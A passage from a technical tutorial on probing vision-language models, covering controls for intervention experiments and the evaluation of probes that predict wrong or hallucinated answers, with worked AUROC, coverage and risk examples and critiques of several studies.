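FLIP met all four at this position but not at the earlier layers tested. Two other models showed the same pattern, although the largest gain for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 0.8 points.

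The criteria are useful, but they don't rule out that an intervention may simply make the model list more objects. That would raise recall, which doesn't penalise extra boxes, and could reduce counting errors if the model tends to undercount. It would not help with yes-or-no questions about left and right. Measuring how many of the boxes are wrong would test this explanation. FLIP also doesn't target a particular property, so it cannot show whether the model uses what a given probe finds. Juanico and Atienza present it as a way to choose places for more detailed experiments.

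### Controls

Suppose a researcher removes a probe's red–green direction and the model starts to misname traffic lights. Four controls help to interpret this:

- **Random directions of equal size.** Hidden states vary little along most directions, so removing a random one may change almost nothing. A fairer control subtracts a random vector as long as the component that the real intervention removed. A stricter one uses the direction for another property, such as the colour of a car.
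- **Unrelated questions.** The answer to "How many people are waiting?" should stay the same. If it changes too, the intervention probably did general damage.
- **Several strengths.** The effect should grow over some range before the model's answers break down. An effect that appears only at the largest strength is suspicious.
- **Images without the concept.** Removing the direction should not affect answers about a photograph that shows no traffic light. If adding it makes the model report a light that isn't there, the vector carries more than colour.

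Stronger interventions usually remove more of the property but also do more collateral damage, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores an intervention on completeness C (how fully it changes the property) and selectivity S (how well it preserves the others), both from 0 to 1, and combines them as

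R = 2CS / (C + S).

An intervention with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 scores 0.64. Doing nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so it scores 0.

Testing the direction under a new prompt also helps. *TRAPSBench* (2026) did this with video questions that lack a definite answer. A direction extracted from Qwen3-VL-8B under one prompt still changed the model's behaviour under another.

### When the answer does not change

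A model may use information even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the traffic-light model instead uses h₁ + h₂ as its score for "red". Removing h₂, the lamp's position, lowers the score for a red light from 2 to 1, but the answer is still "red" because the colour is enough. Recording the scores as well as the answers would reveal the effect.

The model can also recover what the researcher removed. If the image tokens stay intact, the last token can collect the colour again in the next layer, much as the model that Salazar and colleagues studied could switch routes when recognising objects. Removing the direction at every later layer and relevant position makes recovery harder. Some of the information may also survive in a form that a linear projection doesn't remove, so it is worth training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the changed states.

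Adding a direction to a model's activations can fail to improve accuracy because the direction is too general. Deng and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between geometry diagrams with and without helpful extra lines, then added the resulting vector while models solved problems. This raised the scores of words like "parallel" but not words like "connect", and accuracy hardly improved. They conclude that the models treat such lines as visual features, not as steps towards a solution. But each problem needs a different line, and a vector averaged over many problems can't specify which one to draw.

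A null result means more if the same intervention, at the same layer and strength, changes the model's answers about a property it is known to use. There must also be room for the intervention to have an effect, and there was none for arrow direction in the study by Yoshida and colleagues.

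## Using probes to predict wrong answers

A probe can also predict whether the model's own answer is wrong. If a user asks a VLM what colour a traffic light is and the probe indicates a high chance of error, the system can decline to answer, ask for a clearer photograph or pass the question to a larger model. The probe is trained on labels for whether the model's answer was right, or whether the image supports it. A probe on the last token of the prompt can predict an error before the model generates its answer, while a probe on generated tokens does so later.

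### AUROC, coverage and risk

Suppose a model answers ten questions, three of them wrongly, and a probe gives each answer an error score:

| Error score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer scores higher. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.90 scores higher than all seven right answers, the one at 0.70 higher than six, and the one at 0.35 higher than four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

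The system also needs a threshold for declining to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| The system declines if the score is above | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.85 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.33 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

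Declining questions at random would leave the risk at 30% on average, whatever the coverage. With a useful probe, risk falls as the system answers fewer questions, so a fair comparison of two methods requires measuring their risk at the same coverage.

### Unanswerable and deceptive questions

An early study of this kind on VLMs focused on the model's output scores, although it also tested hidden states. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, trained linear classifiers on the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary when it is about to choose the first token of its answer. LLaVA has 32,000 such scores. They tested seven VLMs on several tasks, two of which concern faulty questions:

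- **Unanswerable questions.** Blind people took the photographs in the VizWiz dataset and asked questions about them, and some of the photographs don't show enough to give an answer.
- **Deceptive questions.** An example is "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on vectors from CLIP, an older model that turns images and texts into vectors. LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder. The table gives the AUROC.

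| Input to the classifier | Unanswerable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 0.800 | 0.498 |
| CLIP, question only | 0.716 | 0.921 |
| CLIP, image and question | 0.862 | 0.912 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token scores | 0.901 | 0.972 |

The 0.972 is less impressive given that a classifier that receives only the question gets 0.921. Nobody can tell from the words "three cats" how many cats are in the picture, so the deceptive questions must differ from the normal ones in some other way. GPT-4 wrote both kinds from different instructions, which probably gave them different styles. Zhao and colleagues also interpret the CLIP results as a sign of dataset bias, and they recommend pairing similar questions about the same image, one answerable and one not. The 0.800 from the image alone on VizWiz is less worrying, because a badly blurred photograph makes almost any question unanswerable.

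The classifiers did much better than asking the model. When the prompt asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether the question was answerable, the model's own scores had an AUROC of 0.755, while a classifier that used the first-token scores from the same prompt reached 0.902. But the classifier was trained on about 20,500 labelled examples.

These two tasks are not quite the same as predicting errors, because a model can respond correctly to a deceptive question by pointing out the mistake. A third experiment came closer by having the classifiers predict whether the model's answers were right on 1,000 questions from MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. The classifiers did better than asking the model to judge its own answers. However, MathVista mixes multiple-choice questions with questions that require an exact number or a list, so part of the signal may come from the type of question.

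### Failures to recall a fact

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, studied one specific kind of error. A VLM may give the right year when asked when Stonehenge became legally protected, but the wrong year when the question says "the landmark in the image" and comes with a photograph of Stonehenge. To isolate this failure, they kept only questions that met three conditions:

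1. The model could identify the object in the photograph.
2. It answered correctly when it had both the photograph and the name.
3. It could not guess the answer from an uninformative image without the name.

Seven VLMs answered an average of 84.7% of these questions correctly when given the name and an uninformative image, but only 42.1% when given the photograph without the name.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on layer 20 of a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters to predict which of the model's answers to the photograph version were wrong. They compared the probe with two baselines. One always predicts the more common outcome. The other predicts that an answer is wrong if its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to its own words, is above a threshold. The table gives accuracy in percent.

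| Dataset | More common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (sums and products) | 81.5 | 55.0 | 99.3 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 64.0 | 65.0 | 98.1 |
| Food | 66.5 | 67.7 | 94.6 |
| Landmarks | 52.8 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| OK-VQA | 51.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

The first four datasets are the controlled ones. Probes score above 92% on them, so the hidden states separate right from wrong answers in this data very well, but the separation may not be about the recall of facts. In the digits dataset, for example, the model has to add a number to the digit in the image or multiply the two. If the model usually fails at multiplication, a probe could do well by telling the two operations apart. Likewise, if the model gets most questions about a particular landmark wrong, a probe could predict those errors by recognising the landmark, as long as it also occurs in the probe's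 training data.

It is also unclear whether this probe can predict a wrong answer before the model generates it, because the paper describes the probed position once as the last input token and once as the final output token.

OK-VQA is a harder test because its questions concern ordinary photographs, require outside knowledge and did not go through the same filter. The probe's accuracy on it was only 64.3%, about 4 points above the perplexity baseline. Ashok and colleagues also trained a probe on the object, food and landmark data combined, then used it on OK-VQA without retraining to decide when the model should decline to answer.

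| Method on OK-VQA | Coverage (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Transferred probe | 66.6 | 39.2 |
| Average of the two | 59.0 | 41.5 |

With the transferred probe, the system answered 8.6 percentage points more of the questions than with the perplexity baseline, and its risk was 2.9 points lower. It would still answer about 26 of every 100 questions incorrectly.

The paper's abstract has different figures, a coverage gain of 7.87% and a risk reduction of 0.9%, which are described as absolute. According to the paper's results, they are relative changes averaged over four datasets, for the method that combines the probe with perplexity. In percentage points, the average coverage gain is 3.8 and the average risk reduction is 0.3. On the other three datasets, the transferred probe alone had higher coverage than perplexity but also slightly higher risk, so those results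 don't show which method is better.

### HALP: a warning before the first word

*HALP* tests whether probes can predict hallucinations before the model starts to answer. It uses 10,000 questions and eight VLMs with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it a hallucination if it invented objects, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time.

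The probes are small neural networks with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Each reads one of three inputs: the average of the vision encoder's outputs, the last image token in the language model, or the last token of the question. For the two token positions, the researchers trained separate probes at five depths, from the first layer to the last. They trained the probes on 80% of the items and measured AUROC on the other 20%.

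| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token, final layer | Last question token, final layer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 | 0.935, question token, final layer |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.937, question token, halfway |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 0.922, question token, three quarters |
| Phi-4 (5.6B) | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.931, question token, three quarters |
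| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.905, question token, three quarters |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 | 0.927, question token, three quarters |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.926, question token, halfway |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.709, image token, halfway |

The last question token gave by far the best results in seven of the eight models. The researchers suggest that the best layer often lies before the end because the final layers specialise in predicting the next word. The differences between layers are too small to give this explanation much support. With around 220 hallucinations among 2,000 test items, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same items they scored it on.

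An AUROC above 0.9 can still mean many false alarms, because most answers are right. Gemma-3-12B hallucinated on about 11% of the questions. At the threshold with the best balance, its probe caught 71% of the hallucinations, and 57% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would therefore decline 134, and the model would have answered 57 of those correctly. Coverage would be 87%, and risk would fall from 11% to 3.7%. In the six other models with good probes, roughly half of the alarms were false. (The researchers chose the thresholds on the test items, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.)

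### Recognising hard questions instead of wrong answers

A probe can get a good AUROC by learning which kinds of question are hard, even if it can't tell which answers to those questions are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about colour with 90% accuracy and 1,000 about counting with 50% accuracy, and a probe that detects only the question type gives every colour question an error score of 0.1 and every counting question 0.5.

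| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Counting | 500 | 500 | 0.5 |

A random wrong answer is about counting with probability 500/600, and a random right answer is about colour with probability 900/1,400. The probability that the wrong answer gets the higher score is the product of these, 0.536. In another 40.5% of pairs, both answers concern the same type of question, so the scores tie and the pair counts as half. The AUROC is

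0.536 + 0.405/2 = 0.74.

Within each question type it is exactly 0.5. Declining every counting question would lower the risk from 30% to 10% at 50% coverage, so the probe would look useful in practice. But someone who needs to count things would get no answers, and the probe's score would contain no information about an answer beyond its question type.

*HALP* pools six benchmarks, so its probes could benefit from this effect. In Qwen2.5-VL, a probe on the vision encoder's output predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.787, even though that output can't depend on the question. The probe can only have learned which pictures tend to go with wrong answers, perhaps by recognising the benchmark they came from. In Qwen2.5-VL, Phi-4 and Llama-3.2, the probe on the last question token reached about 0.86 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Simple features of the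 prompt may therefore account for much of the final score.

The scores within groups of questions support this only in part. Averaged over the eight models, the AUROC for the last question token was 0.87 on all the data. When the researchers grouped the questions by the kind of error they test for, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. When they grouped them by subject, it was 0.86 for recognising attributes, 0.69 for knowledge and identity, and 0.46 for time and video. The models hallucinated 47% of the time on that last group, so a probe could raise its overall score by flagging the whole group, even if it couldn't rank the answers inside it.

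Based on the paper's average error rates, a rule that used only a question's subject would have an AUROC of about 0.64, so differences between the eight subjects can't explain the whole result. But each subject contains easier and harder kinds of question. Attribute recognition, for instance, includes both colours and counts.

### Baselines for error probes

Comparing an error probe with several simple predictors can show whether the probe detects more than the difficulty of the items. The researcher should fit these predictors on the same items as the probe.

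| Baseline | How to compute it | What a high AUROC suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | Give every item the error rate of its type in the training data | The probe may only recognise hard types |
| Answer length | Count the tokens in the answer | Long answers contain more errors |
| The model's confidence | Take the probability of the chosen answer, or the average log-probability of its tokens | The output already contains the warning |
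| Text-only classifier | Train it on the question's words and any answer options | The wording predicts the error |

A long answer has more chances to be wrong than a short one. If each statement is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with one statement contains an error 5% of the time, and an answer with ten contains at least one about 40% of the time. A probe that reads the prompt before the answer is generated can still use length to predict errors if the question shows that the answer will be long.

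Confidence is usually the most important of these baselines in practice, because it needs no labels and no access to hidden states. Ashok and colleagues include it as perplexity. On the digits, though, the perplexity threshold was a weak baseline, doing much worse than always predicting the more common outcome. Comparing AUROCs would not have required choosing a threshold. *HALP* reports none of the four baselines.

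A probe can beat each baseline separately and still add no information to the baselines combined. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 might only be combining the question type (0.74) with the model's confidence (0.80). To check, one can train a logistic regression on all the baselines together, add the probe's score as another input, and measure how much the AUROC rises on held-out items.

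Error detectors also need a baseline that uses only properties of the image. In the counting study by El-Shangiti and colleagues, the detectors may have learned to recognize crowded pictures. A classifier given only the number of objects would show how much of their accuracy this could explain.

### Word position in captions

Research on image captions shows that a trivial baseline can be strong. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six VLMs describe 5,000 photographs and compared seven methods for detecting objects mentioned in the description but absent from the photograph. The methods compute a score from the model's outputs, hidden states or attention, without training on labelled examples.

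The researchers added a baseline that uses only a word's position in the caption. VLMs tend to mention large, obvious objects first and hallucinate more near the end, so the baseline rates later words as more likely to be hallucinated. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | the probability of the word | 0.703 |
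| Entropy | how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words | 0.719 |
| Contextual Lens | similarity between the word's hidden state and the image tokens | 0.732 |
| Internal Confidence | how strongly the image tokens predict the word | 0.762 |
| GLSim | similarity to the image tokens and to the prompt's last token | 0.795 |
| Prelim Attention Score | attention from the word to the earlier words of the caption | 0.812 |
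| Summed Visual Attention Ratio | attention from the word to the image tokens | 0.813 |
| Word position | the number of tokens before the word | 0.797 |

On average, the best method beats the word-position baseline by less than 2 points, but the gap varies by model. On Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim scored 0.802 and word position 0.722, while on LLaVA-1.5-13B no method beat word position divided by caption length.

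To test whether the methods depend on position, Chen and colleagues took object words from the fifth sentence or later, deleted all the sentences before them and computed the scores again. Deleting those sentences changes the word's position but also removes their content. In a second version, they therefore replaced the sentences with uninformative text, which left the position almost unchanged. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in the two attention scores, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. The result for attention to earlier words makes sense, because a later word has more earlier words to attend to.

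Two more tests confirmed the problem on the same model. When the researchers kept the captions and labels but replaced every photograph with a grey image, the two attention methods detected hallucinations almost as well as before, so their scores can't have depended on whether the words matched the picture. When the researchers prompted the model to mention the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions, and both methods fell to near chance.

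Word position matters little for VQA with one-word answers, but it becomes relevant when a model writes a long answer and a method checks each object in it. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods that rely on position may be less useful for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, but they did not test this. A trained probe might use position less than these scores do, or it might use it more, because hidden states usually carry position and using it would help the probe fit the training labels.

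The grey-image test also applies to error probes. It replaces the photograph with a grey image, keeps the question, the model's original answer and that answer's label, and runs the probe on the new hidden states. If the AUROC hardly falls, the probe relies on the text. A large fall is less conclusive, because the probe did not train on hidden states from grey images.

The weaker methods were still useful in combination. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all seven scores plus word position, using captions for other photographs. On LLaVA-1.5-13B it reached an AUROC of 0.89, 0.06 higher than word position alone. Adding the two attention scores to word position did not improve on position alone, but adding any of the other groups of methods did.

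### Transfer to other datasets, questions and models

A probe that has learned the difficulty of particular question types will fail when those types are missing or have different error rates. The clearest test for this is to leave a whole dataset out of training. *HALP* doesn't do this, since its random split puts questions from the same benchmarks in both the training and test sets. Training on five of its six benchmarks and testing on the sixth, holding out each benchmark in turn, would show whether its probes detect something more general than the difficulty of question types.

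The transferred probe in the study by Ashok and colleagues passed such a test on OK-VQA, although the result was modest. A threshold may also not give the same coverage on new data. In the same study, probes trained on the other datasets had a coverage of 52% on everyday objects and 67% on OK-VQA. Someone who needs a particular coverage or risk therefore has to set the threshold again on labelled examples from the new data. This takes far fewer examples than training a probe, because there is only one number to fit.

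A probe can also be tested on a different style of question. In *The First to Know*, the prompt for LLaVA-1.5-7B contained the plain question, added a hint or asked directly if the question was answerable. The AUROC for unanswerable questions was between 0.899 and 0.902 for all three styles. But each style had its own classifier, so the result shows that the information is available under all three, but not whether one classifier would work for all of them. Moving from yes-or-no questions to open ones is probably harder, because the last token then precedes a different kind of answer. About two thirds of the questions in *HALP* are yes-or-no questions, so a separate AUROC for the rest would be informative.

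Moving a probe to a different model is harder still, because the entries of the hidden state have no shared meaning across models trained separately. Related models may have more in common. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the VLMs built from them. For every attention head, they trained a probe to distinguish truthful from hallucinated answers, given a text or an image as context. The probe's validation accuracy is the head's "Truth Score". They then measured how well the scores of corresponding heads correlate between two models.

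| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same family, comparable data | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Same family (Vicuna and two LLaVA models), different datasets and kinds of input | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna and an unrelated model, Mistral-7B | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The attention heads that separate truthful from hallucinated answers in a language model therefore tend to do so in VLMs fine-tuned from it, even when the probes are trained on different data. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning changing the heads' weights only slightly. The average difference was about 0.03 between Vicuna and the LLaVA models, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

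These correlations compare which heads score high in each model. They don't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The same head could allow 80% accuracy in both models even if the two probes' weights point in different directions. Mistral may also have high-scoring heads despite the near-zero correlation, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and the fifth head in one model has no reason to match the fifth head in an unrelated one. A researcher could use scores from the base language model to decide which heads to probe in a new VLM of the same family, but would still need labelled answers from that VLM to train and test the error probe.
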